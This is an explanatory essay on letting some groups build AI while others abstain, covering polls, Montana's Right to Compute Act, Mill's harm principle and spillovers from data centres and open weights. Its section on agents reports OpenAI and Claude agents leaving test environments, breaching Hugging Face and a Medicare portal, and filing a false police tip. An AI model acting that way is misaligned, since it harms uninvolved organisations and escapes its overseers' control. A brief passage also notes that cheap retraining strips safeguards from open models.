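# Letting some groups build AI while others abstain

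## What is being decided, and who decides it now?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought only humans could do, such as writing, programming or holding a conversation. Developers make most of it through a process called training. A program goes through huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers until its answers are good, and the result is called a model.

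Some people want to build AI of every kind. Some want none of it in their town, school or workplace. Others accept most AI but want nobody to build the most powerful systems. One proposal is to let each group decide for itself, where a group is any body that makes the choice collectively, such as a town, state, country, religious community or company. This raises two questions. Should some groups be allowed to build AI if doing so affects people who took no part in it? And can other groups really abstain, or does AI reach them whatever they decide? Economists call an effect on outsiders, such as smoke from a factory, an externality or spillover.

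At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest AI models. Models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time are called frontier models. Chinese developers are some months behind. They release many of their best models as open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained numbers (the weights), run the model and change it, and nobody can recall it. More than a billion people use AI. Much of the argument is about a further step, superintelligence, which means AI that far surpasses humans at almost all mental tasks.

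### Five decisions

The phrase "building AI" covers several decisions, and different people make them. Calls to "democratise" AI also combine separate aims. In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?* (2024), the policy researcher Elizabeth Seger distinguished four: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, a wider share of its profits and a wider say in governing it. These aims can conflict. For example, if the public is given a say and wants to restrict access to a model, following its wishes excludes developers who hoped to work on that model.

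| Decision | Who decides today | What abstaining means |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | The company, under whatever duties its government imposes | Training no such model, or none above a certain level |
| Publishing a model's weights | The company that trained it | Keeping the weights private, with or without selling access |
| Hosting a data centre | The company picks a site; local and state authorities grant or refuse permits | Refusing the permit |
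| Putting a model into a service | The business, school, hospital or agency that runs the service | Running the service without AI |
| Using a finished model | The person, within the rules of an employer, school or country | Doing without it, for everything or for some tasks |

Training, releasing and hosting models count as building AI. Working with a finished model or putting one into a service counts as use. A group can abstain from building AI and still use it. For example, residents of a town that turns down a data centre can still use models that run in data centres elsewhere.

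Whether to train a frontier model is mostly up to the company that pays for it, and no federal law in the United States requires the company to ask permission first. After a White House meeting with technology leaders in 2026, President Trump said that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to test a model for serious dangers if its training uses more than a set amount of computation. On a Carnegie Council podcast, Seger called computation a terrible proxy for what a model can do, though a clean one. She also pointed out that lawmakers had not yet worked out what should happen when a test finds a danger. Some proposals go further with a threshold rule, which would leave AI below a stated level to each group's choice and put AI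 above it under common control. For now, a town has no part in the decision to train a model, and neither does a country without its own frontier developer.

The company also decides whether to publish the weights, and that decision is harder to reverse than any other in the table. After a full release, a group that wanted the weights kept private has no decision left to make. On the podcast, Seger compared weights to a music file, a string of numbers that does nothing until you have the right software to play it. Training a large model from scratch can cost billions of dollars, but someone who holds the weights can adjust them for a particular purpose, good or bad, with little data or computing power. She thinks many of the harms of release require only the weights, whereas many of the benefits, such as outside study of how the developer made the model, also require the training code and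 documentation. Companies have options between secrecy and full release, such as letting customers adjust a model through an interface while the weights stay on the company's own machines.

Local authorities have the most control over data centres, which need land and a great deal of electricity. A survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported by The Pulse of NH, found that about two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres in the country and even more oppose one in their own community. Some places have held votes on the matter. A town that refuses a data centre avoids the building and its demands on the local grid, but the company can still train its model somewhere else.

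Abstaining from AI is awkward when it is part of a service, because the people who run the service decide whether to include it, and the people who rely on the service often find out afterwards. By the time WTOP News published *How US adults are using AI, according to AP-NORC polling* (2025), Google, the dominant search engine, had been putting AI-written answers at the top of its results for more than a year. A freelance data scientist in the article, who lives in Los Angeles, usually scrolls past these answers, but she has to do so again with each search. An audiologist in Des Moines avoids AI for medical advice, but the hearing aids she recommends to patients contain it.

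### How many people use AI, and how many chose to

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 American adults that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, conducted in February 2026. It found that 49% use chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from 33% in 2024, and 51% do not. About a quarter use one every day. It also found that 60% read AI summaries in search results, 30% do not, and 10% are not sure whether they ever have.

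If 51% of adults use no chatbot and 60% read AI summaries, then at least 11% read AI-written text without using a chatbot.

Other surveys define "use" differently and get different numbers. In the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation that runs national polls, the share of Americans who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. The share who never use it at work fell from 58% to 45%. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, 67% had used AI at least a few times in the previous month, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Depending on the question, roughly three in ten to half of American adults abstain from using AI, and their number is falling.

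Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, but some of them presumably do so because an employer expects it, so counting users does not measure how many people chose to use AI. In an earlier survey by the Pew Research Center (2025), a majority wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

### What people want

In October 2026 a poll by the Associated Press and NORC asked Americans about the pace of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said too fast. Gottfried and colleagues had asked a similar question in February and offered "not sure" as an answer. With that option, only 19% chose "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", but 63% chose "too quickly".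 The view that AI is developing too fast therefore seems to be the most stable of the three.

Wording matters more when pollsters ask about AI in general. For that reason, Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. Many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 37% did so, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

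Few of these worried people want AI to end. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public wants AI slowed and wants the government to restrict it, but also thinks the United States must develop it faster than China. Separate polls cover whether to forbid superintelligence. Americans agree much less about who should slow AI. In a December 2025 poll of registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% said the industry itself should oversee AI, 26% said state governments, 24% said Congress and 11% said the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation at all.

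People also judge AI more harshly for society than for themselves. In the poll that The Pulse of NH reported, 57% called it bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. Gottfried and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern, with 40% expecting a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% expecting a negative effect on their own lives. The gap is consistent with many people liking AI for their own use but fearing spillover from other people's use. It may also partly reflect a general habit of rating one's own life above the state of the country.

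The balance of opinion is different outside the United States. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about AI and to think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. So a single worldwide rule, strict or lax, would go against what many people want. But these are averages. Across all 32 countries, excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, and often the same people felt both.

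The number of people who use AI is also a poor measure of how many support building it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reported a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future. Similarly, US adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

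### The question before chatbots

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for abstaining in a 2000 essay for the magazine Wired. He worried about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves. Unlike nuclear weapons, which governments had developed in their own laboratories from materials that had to be mined and refined, these technologies were commercial, and anyone could copy the ideas behind them. Joy considered and rejected two other responses, moving humanity off the Earth and building a shield against each danger. He concluded that the remaining option was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

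Joy's precedent was the American decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for anyone else to do the same. The reasoning was that such weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states or terrorists could then easily duplicate them, so the country was safer if it never made them. This applies well to open-weight models, which are also expensive to make and cheap to copy. It applies less well to models that companies keep to themselves. Joy also knew that one country's decision to stop doesn't bind any other. He thought an arms race was perhaps the greatest risk, and he wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale to prevent one, even if that meant giving up some privacy and trade secrets.

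The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy within months in *Promise and Peril*. He shared Joy's view of the dangers and had helped alert him to them, but thought they disagreed about how broad relinquishment should be. Kurzweil opposed giving up whole fields. He argued that this would mean telling cancer patients that research on their treatment had stopped, and that it would be "economic suicide" for any company or nation that tried it. It would also drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would do it. He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline against making physical devices that can replicate in a natural environment.

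His objection about going underground depends on how easily people can hide the work. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which is hard to conceal, so the objection is weaker against a limit on training than against a limit on running weights that are already public.

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who led artificial-brain projects in Japan and later in China, predicted in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990) that politics would split over whether to build machines far beyond human intelligence, which he expected within a generation or two. He called those in favour "Cosmists", because the machines would probably leave for the cosmos, and those against "Terras", later "Terrans", because they wanted humans to stay dominant on Earth. One of the arguments he gives the Terrans in a later paper is that Cosmists are selfish, because they risk other people's lives as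 well as their own.

De Garis's *The Artilect War* forecasts a war. It argues that the Terrans would have to strike before the machines existed, because afterwards they would lose, and that the Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. De Garis estimated that billions would die by extending a curve through the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars, which is very little evidence for such a figure. He also asked his lecture audiences to vote on whether humanity should build such machines despite the risk, and they usually split between 50/50 and 60/40, in either direction. He expected so even a split to make the conflict more bitter. Yet he noticed that most of his listeners were torn, as he was himself, which is closer to what Ipsos found in 2026 than to two hostile camps.

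The 1990 paper also describes a peaceful solution. Future space technology might carry whole populations of Cosmist scientists to a distant planet, where they could build what they liked and take the consequences. De Garis himself objected that the machines might decide to come back, and that the Terras' defences could not keep them out.

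## Is there a right to build AI?

If the builders moved to De Garis's distant planet, people on Earth would have little reason to stop them. But they share the Earth with everyone else, and some builders claim a right to build anyway. American politicians call this the "right to compute", and in 2025 Montana became the first state to write it into law. Its supporters cite property rights, free speech, the value of many independent experiments and the danger of letting a few people decide who may build.

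### Property, experiments and the burden of proof

The simplest argument for a right to build AI is based on property: people may use their own computers as they like until they hurt someone, and training a model is one such use. Steve Cobb, whose idea led to a proposed amendment to New Hampshire's constitution, said in Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, "You have the right to do something until you violate somebody else's rights." He added that laws against doing bad things already exist. On this view, the state should punish people who use AI for fraud or attacks but should not restrict the AI itself.

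An early model policy, *The Right to Compute Act*, bases the right to compute on freedom of thought. It treats computing as an extension of thinking, much as the press extends speech and weapons extend self-defence. The comparison with weapons also supports limits on building AI, because the United States recognises a right to own guns but does not let private citizens own nuclear bombs.

Other supporters care more about what society learns. Nobody knows in advance which uses of a new technology will turn out well, so thousands of people trying different things should discover more than a committee would. Tanner Avery of the Frontier Institute, the free-market think tank where Montana's bill originated, told Pluribus News that the market should stay open so that ideas can compete. If a start-up fails, its investors lose money and its rivals learn something, whereas a government that wrongly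 bans a technology stops everyone at once, and nobody finds out what they missed. This is a good argument for small, separate experiments, but it is much weaker where one failed experiment could harm everybody, because there may be no second try.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a market-oriented think tank, has long defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new things unless the government shows a serious harm. Drug regulation does the opposite, requiring a company to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Thierer told Pluribus News that a right to compute "reverses the burden of proof", so that innovators are innocent until proven guilty.

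The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose experts can't agree whether a new model would help someone build a weapon. A licensing system would keep the model off the market, while Thierer's rule would allow its release. Criminal courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. Applying the same presumption to technology assumes that blocking a safe product is worse than allowing a dangerous one. That assumption is reasonable for a photo-sorting app but hard to defend for a system that might kill a great many people.

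### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Bartholdi, 2026) makes a strong case that the amendment covers what AI models produce. Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source, and judge it for themselves. Developers also make editorial choices when they select training data and decide what a model will refuse to do. Bartholdi compares these with social media companies' choices about what to show, which were at issue in the 2024 Supreme Court case *Moody v. NetChoice*.

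Both points concern a model's output, and a right to build the model requires a further argument. A newspaper has a right to print, but its printing plant must still follow the fire code. But a government can't silence a newspaper by targeting its supplies. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers. By the same reasoning, a noise limit for all industrial buildings should survive a court challenge, while a rule that singled out AI training because officials disliked the models' answers probably would not.

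The argument for treating the model itself as speech comes from legal fights over encryption in the 1990s. The government classed encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence before he could publish his program online. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court held that source code, the text programmers write, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to teach a class on computer law, won a ruling that stood in 2000. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's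 reasons for restricting it.

No court is known to have extended these rulings to model weights. An analysis in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues that courts shouldn't, because programmers read each other's source code while weights only give instructions to a machine. A defender of extending the rulings could answer that researchers publish and study weights to share what they have learned, though nobody reads billions of numbers as they would read a program.

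A February 2026 decision about files for 3D-printed guns makes that difference more important. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, accepted that the First Amendment can protect code, but ruled against the company because it had not brought enough facts to show that its code was expressive. A developer who wanted protection for weights would probably have to bring facts showing that the weights are expressive. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, urged people to move beyond the slogan "code is speech" and look for good test cases.

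Even if courts recognized a right to build AI, there would still be room for regulation. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported that in March 2026 a court found that a California law requiring developers to disclose facts about their training data probably doesn't violate the First Amendment. The court treated the disclosures as commercial speech, meaning information for customers, which gets less protection.

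### Who gets to decide who may build

Any licensing system needs someone to issue the licences. The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank, warned that limits based on computing power give agencies wide discretion over who may have it. Large companies can also afford the lawyers and paperwork that a licence requires, and small ones often can't. Keith Ammon, the New Hampshire legislator who introduced the amendment, told Pluribus News in early 2025 that three giant companies controlling all of AI would be "a dystopian future". Supporters of a 2026 bill in the same state warned that a few people and organisations could end up controlling computing.

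Open-weight models are the most practical answer to this worry. A company that sells access to a model can raise the price, change how the model behaves or cut off a customer, but it can't do any of this to someone who has already downloaded the weights. A university can examine the weights, a rival can build on them, and a country without a frontier developer can run them on its own machines. Avery objected to putting requirements on AI developers partly because the requirements could squeeze out open-source models and start-ups.

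How well this works depends on the gap between open and closed models. With a lag of some months, open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge for older abilities more than what those companies can do with the newest ones. Open-weight models also depend on companies that can afford to train them and are willing to keep publishing them. Released weights can't be recalled, which protects users but is a drawback if a model turns out to be dangerous.

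It is also hard to blame regulation for concentration, because the leading companies got ahead without any federal licensing rule to hold back their rivals. The main barrier for others is cost. A right to build doesn't help them afford chips, and it protects the three giants as fully as it protects a hobbyist. Ammon's worry is therefore a better argument for exempting small developers from costly rules and for allowing companies to publish weights than for a right to train models that only a few companies can afford.

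### What Montana's law does

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), introduced as SB 212, passed the state senate unanimously and became law in April 2025. It begins with a finding that the rights to property and free expression in the state constitution include a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. These tools include "computational resources", which the Act defines broadly enough to cover laptops, algorithms and data centres.

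Section 3 contains the rule. If the government restricts people's ability to own or use these resources privately for lawful purposes, the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This closely follows strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts apply to laws. A city defending an ordinance has to clear several hurdles:

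- The ordinance must serve an interest "of the highest order" in protecting the public.
- No less restrictive measure would achieve the same thing.
- The city can demonstrate that the restriction is necessary.
- The ordinance doesn't catch people or activities it has no need to catch.

The Act gives four examples of a compelling interest. The government may require risk policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls, and it may act against deception and fraud. It may protect people, especially minors, from those who knowingly spread deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content. It may also prevent or end common-law nuisances from data centres, such as noise that keeps neighbours from enjoying their property. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could accept other interests.

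Section 3 refers to restrictions that infringe "citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", which a court could take to mean either that every restriction on computing infringes those rights or that the test applies only to restrictions that do. The findings support the broader reading, since they apply the test to "any restrictions". The word "lawful" also limits the protection, because the legislature decides what is lawful.

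Only Section 4 of the Act puts a duty on users of AI. Anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure and makes or strongly influences "consequential decisions" must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. They can write the policy after the system is running. The Act doesn't define a consequential decision, name an agency to check the policy or set a penalty. It also exempts chatbots whose terms of use forbid unlawful content. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* describes the law as also requiring a way to shut such systems down, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

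Eric Gastfriend, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Pluribus News that the idea was "deeply out of touch", since polls show that the public wants rules for AI. Public opinion is a weak objection to a real right, because rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. But Montana's Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or make exceptions. In practice it restrains cities, counties and state agencies far more than it restrains the legislature that passed it.

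### Similar bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that drafts model bills, has based one on Montana's law. Its *Right to Compute Act* repeats the law's findings and test almost word for word but leaves out the duty on critical infrastructure. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* counted five right-to-compute bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. LSSC, which opposes state laws that override local ones, objects that most of these bills would set a very high legal bar for any local rule on AI.

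New Hampshire has tried twice to establish such a right. Its House rejected a constitutional amendment by voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6*. The amendment would have bound the legislature, which Montana's statute can't do. An ordinary bill, HB 1124, passed the House in March, but the Senate sent it for further study in May and it did not become law. Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) lists 108 public submissions on the bill, 96 of them opposed.

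The *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would protect the "development" and "deployment" of computing resources by name, so it comes closer than Montana's law to an explicit right to build. It would bind local governments and state agencies but expressly exempts the General Assembly. A House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, but the full House had not voted on it by August. South Carolina's bill went to a committee in January 2026 and was still there in March.

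### Mill's harm principle

Cobb's slogan resembles a much older idea. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. He thought people should be free to make choices that mainly concern themselves. Once someone's conduct damages other people's interests, or creates a definite risk of damage, he thought society could interfere, but only if that would do more good than harm.

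Cobb's rule protects builders until they violate someone's rights. Mill allows intervention earlier, once they pose a definite risk of harm.

Mill regarded trade as a social act, because selling goods to the public affects other people. He favoured free markets because he thought they gave better results, and he kept that argument separate from his defence of personal liberty. A company that sells AI to millions of people could appeal to his case for markets, but not to his defence of personal liberty.

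Some of Mill's other views would help builders. He didn't think people who lost out in fair competition had a claim against the winners, so he might not have counted a job lost to AI as a harm that justifies force. He also opposed banning poisons, because they have innocent uses, but he would have let the law require sellers to record who bought them and why. A register of who obtains a dangerous model would be similar, but it couldn't work for an open-weight model.

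So the strength of the right depends on how much a particular system spills over onto other people.

### A hobbyist, a data centre and a frontier model

If a hobbyist trains a small model at home to sort photographs, almost all the consequences fall on the hobbyist, so Mill would protect the activity. A Montana town that banned it would lose in court because it couldn't name a compelling interest. If the same person uses the same computer to download a powerful open-weight model and remove its safeguards, the risk to others may be much greater. Montana's Act still protects this if no other law forbids it, and a new law against it would have to pass the strict test.

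The first court case under the Act is about data centres. In October 2026 the city council of Missoula tightened its zoning rules to keep data centres from expanding there. CubCloud AI, a local company with 18 employees and an 850-square-foot data centre, sued on 4 November (Yellowstone Public Radio, *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana*, 2026). Its lawyers argue that a rule broad enough to cover such a small business can't be narrowly tailored (Fairbanks, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*, 2026). The city replies that the Act doesn't let data centre companies "locate wherever they please". Joshua Rhines, CubCloud's chief executive, agrees that much larger data centres need strict regulation (MTPR, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*, 2026).

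The Act has no separate rule for large data centres, but a large one is more likely to cause a nuisance. Lawyers for Missoula County have advised that the Act probably rules out a complete ban. Kidston reports in *Missoula County accepts report in pursuit of data center regulations* that the county may still be able to regulate noise, backup power, water use and location. In Yellowstone County, where a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre, officials were less sure. "We don't know what we have the power to do," the commission's chair said in Vanderby's *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (2026).

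These rules cover a data centre's effects on its neighbours, so they are little use to a community that objects to AI itself and doesn't want to help build it. Under Montana's test, that objection probably isn't a compelling interest. A strong individual right to build can therefore prevent a community from refusing to host a data centre.

A frontier training run is the hardest case for the Act. Suppose Montana ordered a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, even though the Act doesn't list it, and testing is much milder than a ban. It would be harder to show that the order is "demonstrably necessary". ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* praises this kind of standard because it keeps government focused on "tangible, evidence-based threats". But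 the state might need the test results to prove that the threat is real, and without that proof it might not be allowed to require the tests. Section 4 wouldn't help, because it applies only to AI that controls critical infrastructure. Congress could still require the tests, since the Act does not limit federal law.

Mill's principle gives a frontier developer less protection than Montana's Act does. The developer plans to sell its model to the public, which makes building it a social act. If the warnings about such models are right, the model also endangers many people who will never use it and who live far outside Montana. Even people who doubt the warnings can't call the training run a private matter, though they can argue that the risk is too speculative to count as definite.

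## When does one group's AI become other people's business?

Almost anything a group does affects somebody else. A new bakery takes customers from the old one and brings delivery vans into the street, yet few people think the neighbours should be able to forbid it. A spillover is therefore not enough, by itself, to give outsiders a say over who builds AI. Its seriousness depends on three tests:

- Containment: can the builders keep the effect to themselves?
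- Reversal: if the effect turns out badly, can anyone undo it?
- Compensation: can the builders make it up to the people they hurt?

Failing one test doesn't settle the question. Cars injure people who never agreed to the risk, but society allows driving partly because drivers carry insurance. Builders have the weakest claim to decide alone when a project fails all three tests, because outsiders then suffer a lasting loss without compensation.

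| What the group builds | Containment | Reversal | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local model | Yes, unless the owner uses it against others | Yes, by deleting it | Yes, through the ordinary courts |
| Data centre | Partly: noise stays nearby, power costs and carbon dioxide don't | Mostly, though emissions stay in the air | Yes, if regulators make the company pay |
| Open-weight release | No | No | Rarely, because nobody can trace all the copies |
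| Agents that act on the internet | Not reliably | Partly: victims can repair systems but can't recall copied data | Usually, once victims know who is responsible |
| Superintelligence | Probably not | Probably not | Not after a catastrophe |

The hobbyist's photo-sorting model passes all three tests easily, but the other rows need evidence.

### Data centres: power, water and noise

The biggest dispute about data centres is over household electricity prices. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that the growth of data centres between 2019 and 2024 cut the average household's electricity price by about 6%. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a large new customer helps to pay for wires that are already there. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities fund. Companies may pick states where power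 is cheap, so a simple comparison of states could mislead. The study therefore predicts where data centres went using the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947, which should have no other effect on power prices today. The highway plan predicts data centres only weakly, which makes the 6% imprecise, but a statistical test suited to weak predictors still ruled out a price rise.

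Researchers at Cornell University studied four large grids up to 2025 and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports that data centres raised the wholesale prices that utilities pay by almost 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and about 17% around Dallas. In 2025 data centres caused $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs and were billed about $3 billion, while households caused just under $3.5 billion and were billed more than $16 billion. The formulas divide costs according to past consumption, which is zero for a data centre that hasn't been built yet.

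According to Infobae's *Los centros de datos de IA castigan con facturas hasta un 76%* (2026), residents of New Jersey and Pennsylvania have helped pay for grid upgrades connected with data centres in Virginia. West Virginia and Ohio had the largest cost increases in the Cornell study and some of the lowest use of generative AI, so people who abstain from using AI can still pay for it.

The two studies are compatible because Watten and colleagues measured what households across the country paid up to 2024, while the Cornell team measured wholesale prices and construction costs in four grids, some of them already stretched. Kantra, in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*, notes that a wholesale increase doesn't produce an equal increase in bills. Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* reports a third estimate,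 from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, covering 42 utilities. By this estimate, data centres accounted for $1.70 per megawatt-hour of the rise in household prices between 2020 and 2025, or about 4% of it. That is $1.70 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month.

The effect could become much larger. A new customer benefits a grid with spare capacity, but a full grid has to add capacity, and Watten and colleagues warn that supply limits could reverse their result. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas and finds an extra 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for the same home. Allowing new gas plants near the data centres lowers the increase to 0.92 cents, while exempting data centres from shared transmission charges raises it to 1.87 cents. Regulators can therefore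 reduce this spillover substantially without banning anything. In March 2026 seven technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need, but the pledge is voluntary.

The effects of water use are more local. According to *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025), Meta's data centre in Newton County, Georgia, reportedly accounts for about 10% of the county's daily water use, and neighbours describe problems with water pressure and quality. Ruddock also cites a forecast that American data centres could use as much water as 10 million people by the end of the decade. That is equivalent to about 3% of the US population, a modest demand nationally, but it could be a serious problem in a dry county with several data centres.

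Evidence is thinnest for noise. *Local Governments are Learning How to Negotiate With Data Center Developers* (Jordan and Stoll, 2025) describes complaints and new rules, such as a requirement for noise studies in Chandler, Arizona, but gives no decibel levels. Unlike noise, carbon dioxide spreads worldwide and stays in the air after the machines stop. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* reports a Harvard-led estimate that generating electricity for 403 large American data centres emits about 26 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than Kenya emits.

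The writer Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, thinks data centres burden their neighbours no more than other industry does, as far as he can tell, and that most of the frightening stories about them prove unfounded when examined. If so, the remedies for other industry should work here too. Henrico County in Virginia, for example, put $60 million of data-centre revenue into a housing fund, which should support 750 homes. But people can't bargain over burdens they don't know about. Ruddock recounts how officials in The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep the water use of Google's data centres secret because they had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

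### Published weights

A group that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, even if it closes its data centres. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes a finding by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent. Making a working weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, but a developer who regrets publishing a model can't count on its safeguards to limit the damage.

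Compensation is difficult because the developer doesn't know who has copies of the AI, and a person who misuses one may be anonymous, penniless or abroad. A court could make the developer pay instead, but it could collect no more than the developer owns.

Good effects are just as hard to take back. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was investigating an intrusion into its systems. Commercial frontier models refused to analyse the records because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, so that the analysis sent no sensitive data outside the company.

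### Agents that reached outsiders

The intruders at Hugging Face were OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities and had not intended them to leave the test. They reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials, but the platform found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI (2026) later found that its agents had also entered four accounts on four other services. In an independent review, the research institute METR counted roughly 700 agents in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

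Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Such failures were rare, but companies run so many tests that a rare failure still affects somebody.

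Public bodies were affected too:

- On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, who called the impact "relatively minor".
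- On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site's records marked it as spam and no investigator received it, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).
- Other Claude models used federal, state and local government websites in ways Anthropic had not intended. In two cases they obtained for free public data that normally costs money, as Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports.

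None of these organisations had agreed to take part in a test. The damage was small and mostly repairable. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. Containment is the larger worry, because AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

Compensation depends on victims finding out. OpenAI told the Australian government about the June breach on 10 September, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that it did so by email to a public mailbox. Philadelphia's police waited almost as long to be told. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself but didn't know whose agents were responsible until OpenAI came forward. The law is also unsettled. Pennsylvania's ban on false reports to the police applies to "a person"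 who knows the report is false, and an Australian taskforce is examining whether the country's laws suit AI agents.

### Superintelligence

Nobody is known to have built a superintelligence, so the evidence here consists of arguments. Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that such a system would give people, whether or not it obeyed them. It might discover a cheap way to kill most of humanity, which he calls a "recipe for ruin". Containment would fail because others could copy the system or build their own. Reversal would fail because knowledge of the recipe could not be erased, and compensation would be meaningless for victims who had died.

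All this depends on whether such recipes exist, and Nielsen admits that nobody knows of one. He also takes seriously the objection that societies usually let people innovate and fix problems as they arise, as they did with the ozone hole. He answers that this works only if change is slow enough for institutions to keep up. Someone who expects slow progress, or who doubts that cheap recipes for ruin exist, can reasonably place superintelligence much closer to the other rows of the table.

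### Benefits that cross borders

A medicine that one country discovers with AI can treat patients everywhere. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told a software maker about flaws that OpenAI's models had found in its product, and the maker could then fix them for all its customers. People in other countries can also use cheap open-weight models. These benefits count against a ban, because it would take them away from people who had no more say than the people at risk.

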